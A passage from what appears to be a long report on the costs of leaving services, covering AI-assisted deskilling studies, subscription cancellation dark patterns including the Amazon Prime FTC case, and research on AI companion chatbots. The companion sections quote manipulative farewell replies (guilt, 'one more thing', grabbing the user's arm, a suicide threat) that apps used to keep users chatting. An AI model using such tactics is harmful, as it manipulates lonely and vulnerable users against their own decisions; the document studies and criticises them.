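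A genuine commitment can also outlast the aim behind it. If the patient decides, after some thought, that she no longer wants to lose weight, the deposit penalizes her for missing a goal she has dropped. A well-designed commitment therefore has an exit slow enough that people can't use it during a passing craving but can after a settled change of mind. It also matters who keeps the forfeited deposits. A company that keeps them earns more when its customers miss their targets, so it has a reason to set targets they will miss.

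### Skills that fade or never form

A person who has let an AI system do a task for her may find the task harder when she stops using the system, even if nobody intended this. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

In one of them, 667 Americans first solved three easy fraction problems alone. Half of them then worked through eleven more with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had the solutions and would give them to anyone who asked. The others had no AI. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. After exclusions, the AI group solved 71% of them on average, and the other group solved 77%. The gap was much larger in an earlier version of the experiment, at 57% against 74%, but the way the researchers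 screened out weak participants probably left more of them in the AI group.

The gap was greatest among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. They were also more likely to skip a problem, although skipping gained them nothing and wrong answers carried no penalty. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised one, because people chose how to use the assistant. It is also unclear whether anyone lost a skill, since the session lasted about 15 minutes and people who had copied answers had less practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based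 productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the researchers removed the assistant, and modest gains for less educated participants.

Research on colonoscopy comes closer to showing the loss of an established skill. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced an AI system that points out polyps. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no randomised control group, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

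A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such a system. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and in 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors did slightly better afterwards, which could also be chance. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

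Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. If so, it would be greatest on the first day after a doctor gave up the AI and then shrink, and an evaluator who measured it only once would get a misleading figure.

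Users' loss of skill is weak evidence of manipulation as long as nobody knows about it. But if a provider has good evidence that its product weakens users' abilities, knows a cheap remedy, such as offering hints before answers, and still leaves the product unchanged, the loss counts at least partly as an imposed cost, unless users knowingly prefer quick answers.

### Power without manipulation

Costs of leaving that are not evidence of manipulation can still matter because they can increase domination. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Frank Lovett defines people as dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them, and he measures this dependence by what it would cost them to leave. A slave whose master will kill her if she runs away is extremely dependent. But a worker with no savings also depends on her employer,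 even if the employer did nothing to make her poor. Lovett favours an unconditional basic income partly because it would let such a worker leave.

On this account, the origin of an exit cost makes no difference to how dependent a person is, and good intentions do not remove the other party's power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing domination, gives the example of a man who rejects patriarchy but may still hold unjust power over women because of what he is in a position to do. It adds that most theorists in this tradition think only agents, beings able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires, can dominate. Whether a chatbot is an agent in this sense is debatable, but the company behind it can raise the price, change the companion's personality or close the service.

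Evaluators therefore have a reason to record both the total cost of leaving and the part of it that is imposed. The total indicates how badly a provider could treat a user before she would leave, while the imposed part is evidence about whether the provider is manipulating her now. A user who adores her AI companion and could cancel it in one click might have a high total cost and almost no imposed cost. She would have little to complain about today, but she would be in a weak position if the company doubled its fee.

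### Would a caring provider have done this?

To decide whether a cost counts as imposed, an evaluator could ask whether a provider who cared only for the user would have created or kept it. If so, the cost does not count against the real provider. The evaluator can apply this rule without finding out what the company's managers were thinking. A cost that a caring provider would have removed counts even if the company left it in place through neglect, although neglect is weaker evidence of manipulation than deliberate design.

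Taken literally, the rule is too strict for ordinary business, because a provider who cared only about the user would presumably charge her nothing. It needs to allow costs that pay for something she received on terms she understood, such as payments for the remaining months of a discounted plan.

Friendship is a useful first test of the rule. If a woman ends a friendship of twenty years, it hurts, and she may lose the only other person who remembers her mother. These costs don't count against the friend, because even a friend who cared only for her would have let the two of them grow close, and closeness always carries the risk of that pain. If the friend also talked her out of meeting other people, the resulting isolation does count, because a caring friend would not have done that. The rule therefore applies to each cost separately, not to the friendship as a whole.

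Asking whether a caring provider would have encouraged the attachment is less helpful when the attachment is to an AI companion rather than a friend. The answer depends on whether the attachment is good for the user, which is often what is in dispute. The evaluator then needs evidence about the user's wellbeing.

Asking what a caring doctor would do mostly gives the right answer about commitment contracts. A caring doctor would accept a deposit that a patient loses for missing a goal, if the patient asked for the arrangement and could afford to lose the money. The doctor would not pick goals the patient was likely to miss, or refuse to release the patient who changed their mind after careful thought.

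Suppose a companion app stores three years of conversations and offers no way to export them. A caring provider would let the user download a copy, so the missing feature counts against the company. The company might reply that it has few engineers and more urgent work, or that an export tool could help someone who had stolen a user's phone. The first reason could justify a delay and the second an identity check, but neither is a good reason for never offering an export. If the company had built a tool to import conversations from its competitors, a shortage of engineers would hardly explain the lack of an export tool. Even with a full copy, the user might find that another companion never sounds quite the same, but that loss does not count under the rule if no provider could prevent it.

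The hardest of these cases involves a user in crisis. She writes that she cannot go on and then tries to log off, and the app shows her the number of a crisis line before it lets her leave. The screen delays her by a few seconds, but it passes under the rule because a caring provider would show it and she may benefit from it. An evaluator who only counted the steps to the exit would mark it as an obstacle.

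A company could imitate this screen to keep people online. To tell the difference, an evaluator could check whether the warning appears only after signs of danger, whether it directs the user to help outside the app, and whether the log-off button still works. A screen that appeared every evening and suggested talking it over with the user's companion would fail this test.

But the rule might also permit the app to refuse to log her off at all, if staying online would keep her safer. By the same reasoning, a provider convinced that its companion was good for lonely people could make it hard for any of them to leave. Caring for the user therefore has to include respecting her decision to go, even when the provider thinks it is a mistake. The provider may warn her and perhaps ask her to wait a moment, but it may not keep her there. Some people would make an exception when a life is at risk,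 just as they would excuse a friend for blocking the door. An evaluator who allows that exception should require evidence that the particular user is in danger, because a general belief that people are better off staying would excuse almost any obstacle.

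## Obstructive design and the difficulty of cancelling

Of the five things a user might leave, a paid subscription is the easiest to study, because a researcher can sign up, cancel and record every step. Much of this research concerns dark patterns, a term the designer Harry Brignull introduced in 2010 for interfaces that serve the provider by steering users into choices they didn't intend. One pattern he named is the roach motel, a service that is easy to join and hard to leave.

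Later classifications, such as the one in *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026), list the roach motel under obstruction. Gray and colleagues defined obstruction as making a process harder than it needs to be to dissuade people from an action. Obstruction also covers obstacles unrelated to leaving, such as hiding the information shoppers need to compare prices. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) drew on 113 publications to sort 68 types of dark pattern into six main categories. Obstruction is one of the smaller ones, and the largest is interface interference, which includes making one button more prominent than another.

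Gray's definition requires an intention to dissuade, and *DECEPTICON* (2025) treats intent as essential to all dark patterns. The test of what a caring provider would have done does not require intent, so it also covers a broken cancellation page that the company never repaired.

### Counting clicks

Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Staying at the Roach Motel*, compared joining and cancelling on 34 news sites. They invented five customers, in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Texas and California, and took out 67 subscriptions in their names in early 2023. They counted each click that led to a new page or task, but not clicks for creating an account or choosing answers in a survey. These are the averages for customers using news sites in their own country:

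| Customer's location | Clicks to join | Clicks to cancel online | Sites that required a phone call to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.1 | 5.1 | 0 of 8 |
| Netherlands | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1 of 9 |
| Britain | 3.3 | 5.4 | 1 of 8 |
| Texas | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1 of 9 |
| California | 3.5 | 5.7 | 0 of 9 |

Cancelling took more clicks than joining in all five places, although the German paper Kieler Nachrichten took five clicks to join and four to leave. Bloomberg had the longest cancellation process, at ten clicks. Customers had to open a help article, start a chatbot conversation, decline a discount, confirm that they wanted to cancel and complete a survey.

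The number of clicks is a poor measure of the effort it takes to cancel. Cancelling at The Daily Wire took four clicks, fewer than at any other site that let the Texan customer cancel online, but she also had to answer three survey questions and type "CONFIRM". The Financial Times and the Washington Post each took six clicks, but one Financial Times page preselected an annual plan, and clicking "Confirm change" bought that plan instead of cancelling, while the Washington Post made the button for continuing to cancel more prominent than the one for staying.

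### Exits by phone

Four of the 67 subscriptions required a phone call to cancel. The Wall Street Journal made the Texan customer call but let the Californian cancel online in five clicks, so the company already had an easier way to cancel that it did not offer to Texans. Because a call has no clicks to count, the average click count for Texas excludes this subscription and makes cancelling there look easier than it was.

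Evaluators can compare calls and websites by time instead. Three of the calls took about three minutes, while the fourth, to the Dutch paper NRC, took more than ten. But Sheil and colleagues cite a 2017 survey which found that people with mental health problems were three times as likely to avoid cancelling if they had to do it by phone. For them, dreading the call may be a bigger obstacle than the time it takes.

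### Wording and extra screens

Confirm-shaming is wording that makes an option seem shameful or foolish because the company doesn't want customers to choose it. After the German customer cancelled Die Welt, the paper emailed to tell her that her decision was a mistake and offered to explain why. The Pioneer, another German site, sent a similar message. Both emails came too late to stop her from leaving, though they might have brought her back. Sheil and colleagues collected such examples but did not measure their effect.

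Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how far dark patterns change people's choices, although they studied refusing an offer rather than cancelling, and combined several patterns. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how they offered identity-theft protection to participants who believed their own money was at stake. In the mild version, people who tried to refuse met extra screens and loaded wording. The aggressive version put more obstacles in their way.

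According to Strahilevitz (2022), 11% of the control group accepted the offer, compared with 26% in the mild version and 42% in the aggressive one. Everyone could refuse, and refusing cost no money. Counting people who abandoned the experiment partway through as refusals lowers the aggressive figure to 37%, which implies that roughly one person in eight in that group dropped out. An evaluator should look for dropouts, because some may have closed the window as the quickest way to refuse.

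At the end, the researchers asked participants to rate how free they had felt to refuse on a seven-point scale. Evaluators of AI systems could ask the same question to learn about pressure that does not appear in a count of screens.

### Accounts that are hard to delete

A person who stops paying for a service may still have an account that holds her data. Schaffner and colleagues studied account deletion on 20 popular social networks. According to *About Engaging and Governing Strategies* (2023), they found that users had difficulty deleting their accounts, and that whether they could delete them completely depended on which version of the service they used.

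*Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of social media settings for teenagers, compared the routes participants took with an expert's route to the same setting. One participant went back and forth through Instagram's menus before finding the deletion page, then hesitated over whether to deactivate the account instead. The gap between the two routes indicates how hard the exit is to find, which an evaluator will miss by counting only the clicks on the shortest route.

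All the platforms in the study offered deletion, but only after a 30-day waiting period, and logging back in during that time could cancel the request. A caring provider might build in a delay, since some people delete their accounts in anger and others have had theirs hijacked. Treating a login as a change of mind is harder to defend, because the user may only have wanted to save a photograph, and the platform could ask whether she still wants to delete her account.

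### Staying without an obstacle

People can also keep paying for a service they no longer want when nobody has made it hard to cancel. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates how much companies earn from such customers, using data from a large payment card network on ten subscription services.

A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels it. When her bank replaces an expired or stolen card, she has to do something to keep the subscription. The date of the replacement has little to do with how much she values the service, so if subscribers were actively choosing to renew every month, cancellations should be about as common in replacement months as in others. Klopack reports in *The subscription trap and the cost of consumer inertia* that they were about four times as common.

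Einav and colleagues estimated from this jump that inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. A service that would earn $100 if its subscribers all cancelled as soon as they stopped valuing it would actually earn about $200. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, gives increases ranging from 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

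The estimate is based on people who had already subscribed, but others may avoid these subscriptions. In Miller and colleagues' study of a news site, consumers foresaw their own inattention and avoided contracts that renewed automatically. Some people whose subscriptions lapsed may also have wanted to stay but not got round to entering a new card number.

It is also unclear why people fail to cancel. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain suggests that people may find cancelling too much effort or may not be paying attention. Einav and colleagues modelled both, but a jump in cancellations does not show whether a customer had given up on a tedious website or forgotten that she was paying. Because some may have forgotten, evaluators should also check whether the provider reminds inactive customers that they are still paying.

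### Amazon Prime

The Amazon Prime case is unusual because internal documents about the process for cancelling the membership became public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023. Amazon had introduced the process in 2016 under the name Iliad, which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

Joining Prime took one or two clicks. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), leaving it on a computer took at least six:

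| Click | What the customer clicked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in one column of a menu | The main Prime page opened |
| 2 | "Manage Membership" | Three options appeared, with "End Membership" last |
| 3 | "End Membership" | A page advertising Prime's benefits opened |
| 4 | "Continue to Cancel" | A page of discounts and other payment plans opened |
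| 5 | "Continue to Cancel" | A page with five options opened |
| 6 | "End Now", the last of the five | The membership ended |

The FTC counted four pages and fifteen options. On a phone, the process took at least eight pages and eight clicks. The advertising and discount pages also had buttons and links that took customers out of the process before they had cancelled. People who had joined through a Fire TV device had to switch to a computer or smartphone, or call customer service, to cancel.

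The labels on the buttons could mislead people too. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), the first "Continue to Cancel" button used to have labels such as "Cancel My Benefits", although clicking it cancelled nothing. Amazon changed the label in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but not in the United States until October 2022. The change made the label clearer but did not reduce the number of clicks.

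One internal document described the goal of Iliad as improving Amazon's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". In December 2020, an internal working group reported that customers had trouble finding the cancellation process, and that some left it early, wrongly believing they had cancelled. A 2021 memo raised the option of one-click cancellation for everyone, but the FTC alleged that the executives responsible made no changes. According to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, documents obtained by the news site Insider showed that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad.

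Cancellations may fall because the process obstructs customers, or because a reminder of the benefits or a discount persuades some of them to stay. Whether those customers go on to use the service is better evidence of obstruction than the fall itself. The FTC presented evidence to the court that many people who started to cancel Prime but didn't finish used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. If the reminders or discounts had persuaded them that Prime was worth keeping, most would presumably have used it.

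The FTC also alleged that Amazon made Prime hard to refuse. One version of the offer had a link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping", an example of confirm-shaming. In September 2020, Amazon introduced a plain "No thanks" button and displayed the price more clearly. Subscription numbers fell, and the company reversed the changes.

Amazon denied wrongdoing and gave the court evidence that customers could easily find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and that other digital memberships had similar processes. It also pointed out that customers could cancel through customer service or online chat, as Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025) reported. ITIF (2023), a technology think tank, called the FTC's complaint weak because its main evidence was the difference between two clicks and six.

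Cancelling Prime in the United States took six clicks, which is also the average that Sheil and colleagues found for American news sites cancelled from Texas, although they and the FTC counted clicks in slightly different ways. This would be a good objection to calling the process obstructive if the click count were the only evidence, but a common practice can still be obstructive. Customers in the European Union had been able to cancel Prime in two clicks since July 2022, after consumer groups complained, while Americans had to wait until spring 2023 for a shorter process. Since Amazon already had a simpler process, it is hard to see the extra steps for Americans as anything but an imposed burden.

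On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He left a jury to decide whether the cancellation process was "simple", as the law requires. Amazon and the FTC settled eight days after the ruling, in the first week of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict.

According to the FTC, the settlement required Amazon to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million consumers affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. That is about $43 each, or roughly three months of Prime. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel by the same method customers had used to join. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) noted that the company and its executives did not admit guilt. The settlement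 is therefore not a legal finding that Iliad was too difficult.

### A ratio for an AI subscription

One simple way to compare services is to divide the number of steps needed to cancel by the number needed to join. By the FTC's count, this ratio was between 3 and 6 for Amazon Prime on a computer.

Suppose the woman with the AI companion subscribed in three clicks, choosing "Upgrade", a monthly plan and "Pay". To cancel, she has to open her profile, the settings, the subscription page and a menu of changes. She then clicks "Cancel", gives a reason, refuses a discount, refuses a one-month pause and confirms. Cancelling takes nine clicks, so the ratio of clicks is 3. If joining took her 30 seconds and cancelling takes three minutes, the ratio of times is 6.

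The company could halve the click ratio by adding three screens to the sign-up process, without making it any easier to leave. Sheil and colleagues warn that companies could use long sign-up processes to get around laws that require cancelling to be as easy as joining. Evaluators should therefore report the number of steps in each direction as well as the ratio.

The ratio also treats every step as equally difficult. Suppose each of the nine screens stops 5% of the people who reach it and still want to leave. About 63% would then finish cancelling (0.95⁹). Now suppose a rival app has the same three-click sign-up but only two cancellation screens, giving it a ratio of 0.67. Its first screen also stops 5%, but its second has a misleading button that stops half the people who reach it, so only about 48% would finish (0.95 × 0.5).

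It would be better to measure completion directly. Evaluators could ask people to cancel, then record how many succeed, how long they take and how many wrongly believe they have finished. People who are following instructions may persist longer than they would at home, so this method could make an exit look easier than it is. The company's records would help, particularly if they show how many customers abandoned a cancellation and then never used the service again.

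Even a good completion rate would measure only the billing process. Before opening the settings, a user might tell her AI companion that she is thinking of leaving. If it begs her to stay and she never reaches the first cancellation screen, the rate will not include her.

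## Chatbots that resist a goodbye

People rarely cancel a subscription, but a woman with an AI companion may end a conversation with it every night. She doesn't have to go through a menu to leave, so if anything holds her back, it is the companion's reply to her goodnight.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, examines these replies in an audit of real apps and a series of experiments. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots before leaving. On three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users did, and they were more likely to do so after a longer conversation. The other users presumably just closed the app, so they would not face pressure triggered by a goodbye.

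### Six ways to answer a farewell

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
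|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer a question | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss by going | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Suggests that the user cannot go without the companion's permission | 13% |
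| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, gave no manipulative replies.

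Some of these classifications are debatable, since friends also say "You're leaving already?" without being called manipulative. But even if none of the premature-exit replies counted as manipulative, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still would.

The result for Flourish suggests that a companion can answer a goodbye without pressure, but it doesn't show that the other companies chose to apply pressure. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from the way companies optimise their models, or from side effects of training. The source of the replies matters less than it might seem for deciding whether the provider imposes the difficulty of leaving, because a provider who cared only for the user would have removed such replies wherever they came from.

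### What the replies did

To test whether these tactics work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 chatbot that imitated the style of companion apps. The researchers then said that the required time was over and asked the participant to send one of three ready-made farewells. Jessie answered with one of six fixed replies, chosen at random. A prominent "End Conversation" button then appeared. Participants could leave by clicking it and confirming their choice, or they could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

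These are the averages for what happened after the goodbye:

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wishes the user a peaceful day | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Coercive restraint: grabs the user's arm and forbids her to go | 63.3 | 1.59 |
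| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing kept them about six times as long and drew more than fifteen times as many messages. The second ratio is so large partly because few people wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The promise kept the average participant about 82 seconds longer. If that happened every night, it would add up to around eight hours a year, but each participant encountered the tactic only once, and its effect may wear off.

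Participants also varied widely in how long they stayed. In the group that heard about one more thing, the standard deviation was 109 seconds, which is more than the average. Some participants must have left almost at once, while others stayed for several minutes.

The researchers had fixed Jessie's sentence about one more thing before the conversation began, so Jessie would have said it whether or not there was anything to add. One could object that anybody would wait to hear more, and that a caring companion might well have something to add, such as a reminder that the user had meant to set an alarm. To judge such a reply in a real app, an evaluator would have to read what came next.

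### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much curiosity, anger, guilt and the expectation of enjoying more conversation contributed to the extra engagement.

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer and wrote more after the chatbot promised one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, probably because angry people wrote a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The result for enjoyment counts against any argument by a company that people stay because they like the conversation. However, participants rated their feelings from memory, and the researchers could not assign feelings at random, so this evidence is weaker than the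 comparison of times and messages.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative message. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. When Jessie claimed to exist solely for them, 54% of those who replied were polite, and one participant kept reassuring the chatbot after making it clear that the conversation was over. Even when Jessie described grabbing people by the arm, 44% of those who replied stayed polite, though a third objected. Part of the effort of leaving therefore went into not being rude, even though they were talking to a chatbot.

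In an April 2026 summary of the work, De Freitas and colleagues add that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. This fits Saghai's view that awareness of pressure helps a person resist it, even if De Marco and Douglas are right that people can sometimes resist pressure without being aware of it.

In an interview in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this does not change how their brains respond. A notice reading "this is an AI" would therefore probably protect people less than one explaining why the chatbot keeps prolonging the conversation.

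### Shorter chats and unhappy customers

The researchers ran another experiment, with 1,160 people, to test whether these tactics depend on a bond with the user. If they did, a tester with a new account would learn little about them. Participants chatted for either five or fifteen minutes before the goodbye, and the promise of one more thing worked equally well after both. It raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but barely changed expected enjoyment.

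This helps evaluators, who could detect the tactic in a few minutes. The same may not be true of appeals to guilt, which could become more powerful as a user grows attached. De Freitas and colleagues doubted from the start that a single short conversation would make people feel very guilty.

A last experiment tested whether manipulative farewells harm the companies that use them. The researchers showed 1,137 people a goodbye and a reply from an invented companion app, then asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after coercive restraint and 70 after emotional neglect. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, which is not significantly different from the neutral reply. Participants rated that promise as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it did not make them more inclined to warn others about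 the app.

The tactic that held people longest therefore did the company no harm in this experiment. De Freitas told Karpas that such tactics may be especially harmful because people don't recognize them as manipulation. A company that removed only the replies its customers complained about would probably keep using this tactic. Complaints and cancellations are a poor substitute for testing. These participants were judging an imaginary app, though, and people do not always do what they say they will.

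### Leaving in two clicks

Every participant who talked to Jessie could leave with two clicks, one on the button and one to confirm. By the measures used for subscriptions, leaving was equally easy for all six groups. Yet changing one reply kept people in the conversation two and a half to six times as long, an effect that counting clicks would not have detected.

For conversations, it makes more sense to measure the time from when the user first says she is leaving to when she has left. Evaluators could also count how many times she has to repeat herself. Some evaluators already look at how chatbots handle a departure. In one test dialogue from *CompanionSafe* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passed because it respected the user's wish to leave.

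The experiment shows that wording alone can delay people, but it is a poor guide to how long such wording delays real users. The participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, not because they had decided to leave. Some may have been happy to go on, in which case the extra minutes did them little harm. A user who has to get up at six might resist more firmly, or she might be too tired to resist.

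Jessie was also new to the participants. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Fifteen minutes with a new chatbot cannot reproduce what it is like to say goodbye to a romantic companion.

### When the relationship has lasted for months

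The romances that Chen and Hiniker studied had lasted between one month and two years, and the pressure often began long before anyone tried to leave. A test that starts when the user says goodbye would miss this early pressure. When one student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what had made it worry. Another companion repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved it. A third sent a woman notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else.

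Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The category includes confirm-shaming, which is much older than AI companions. A companion has more opportunities for confirm-shaming than a cancellation page, because the user talks to the companion every day and has told it what she cares about.

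Responsibility for a reply can be hard to assign. The companion that threatened suicide during a break-up was playing a user-made character, based on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman did not know. The company could attribute the threat to the character. But the company decides what any character on its platform may say to someone who is leaving, and a caring provider would not allow such a threat. The woman did end the relationship, but she told the researchers that the threat had scared her and that she was afraid to try another one. Her account records would not show this harm.

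Other replies are harder to classify. When one user said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion chatbot agreed that it might be good for her, then added that she would always have the chatbot. The added remark could be kind, or it could remind her that she can return to the chatbot if the evening goes badly. If she already saw the chatbot as the safer choice, the remark could keep her from going out without telling her not to.

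Six of the sixteen participants had ended their relationships by the time of the study, so leaving was possible. The interviews can show what forms the pressure takes but not how common it is, because the group was small and the researchers found some participants through public posts about their companions. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share.

A larger collection of real chats gives some idea of how common attachment problems are. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, leaving out pure role-play. They looked for signs that users relied on the AI compulsively, exclusively or in a way that reduced their autonomy. Such reliance can include difficulty disengaging. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 9.8% of the users' messages contained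 one. The researchers found observable harm, such as damage to the user's wellbeing or other relationships, in 10.5% of conversations.

Strong reliance was therefore much more common than visible harm, which is a reason not to treat every attached user as a victim. But a transcript can't show harm that the user never mentions. Many of the histories were also short, and half of the participants whose files had usable dates had been chatting for a few hours or less.

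AI companions may not be unusually habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were the stronger habit. The researchers assigned the activities, so the result may not hold for people who seek out a companion because they are lonely. Still, it is a reason not to infer manipulation from repeated use.

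### What designers could offer instead

For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues read 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Several users had deleted the app many times and reinstalled it whenever they felt low, and 36 posts asked for advice on how to quit. Others stopped using it without much effort once they had made friends or started a relationship. This suggests that how hard it is to leave depends partly on what else a user has in their life, which no app fully controls.

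The researchers used these posts to develop guidelines called CARE, which stands for comprehensive needs, attachment-awareness, respectful empathy and ease of exit. The last principle shares its name with the ease-of-exit test, but it is guidance for designers on what to build.

A later study spelled the principle out. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real. Another kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. For such users, ease of exit would require the following:

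- **Natural endings:** conversations can reach a stopping point, and the companion doesn't prolong them or act jealous, needy or abandoned when the user goes.
- **Pause:** the user can stop all new messages and actions without losing any data.
- **Reset:** she can remove chosen parts of the relationship's history and start again from there.
- **Deletion:** she can erase what the companion remembers about her.
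- **Export:** she can take her history with her, including to another service.

Each of these would remove a different obstacle to leaving. Natural endings would address the farewell tactics, and export would preserve the three years of conversations that a user might otherwise lose. Deletion and export also address opposite complaints about data. One user thought they had only hidden a conversation and later found most of their older chats missing, while another worried that the company might keep data even with chat history switched off.

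Export would not remove everything that makes switching hard. Some users had already copied old conversations into new accounts to continue with the same characters. But one user said that a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same companion.

Whether pausing or deleting a companion makes it easier to leave can depend on the user. A teenager who reinstalls the app whenever she is sad might find it easier to stay away if the companion had been deleted. Someone who is unsure about leaving might never try if the only way out meant deleting everything. *"Death" of a Chatbot* advises developers to give users explicit closure instead of leaving the loss ambiguous, which favours deletion for users who have made up their minds. According to the same study, no major platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. A provider could offer both options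 and let the user choose, as long as the companion does not argue with the choice.

Leaving is also hard when the user doesn't choose it. In November 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18. The company may have had good reasons to protect minors, but many teenagers reported confusion or distress when their access suddenly ended, as Namvarpour and colleagues note in the earlier study. The researchers point out that video game players are less frustrated if they can pause or save their progress before they stop, and suggest that chatbots should also let users finish a thought and save the conversation.

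In the later study, Namvarpour and colleagues propose putting these controls in a software layer around the language model. This layer would manage the companion's memory and permissions, and could check a farewell for guilt or false promises before the user sees it. A company could then keep the controls when it replaced the model.

The researchers have not yet tested that proposal, and the evidence for it comes from people who chose to write about their companions online. Such posts can show what makes leaving hard, but not how many users find it hard or whether a pause button would help them. The researchers warn that giving users more control over a companion's memory could deepen their attachment. They suggest comparing the same companion with and without the controls, and measuring both how easily users can leave and whether they still get the support they value.

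## Laws that require an easy exit

Companies don't have to offer a pause button or a natural ending to a conversation unless a law requires it. Lawmakers first required easy exits for subscriptions, where their most common standard is the symmetry rule, under which leaving must be at least as easy as joining.

Requiring cancellation to be as easy as sign-up saves regulators from having to define "easy" themselves. A company that signs people up in two clicks will struggle to justify requiring six to cancel. But if the rule requires nothing else, a gym that makes people join in person could also make them cancel in person.

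### The federal rule in the United States

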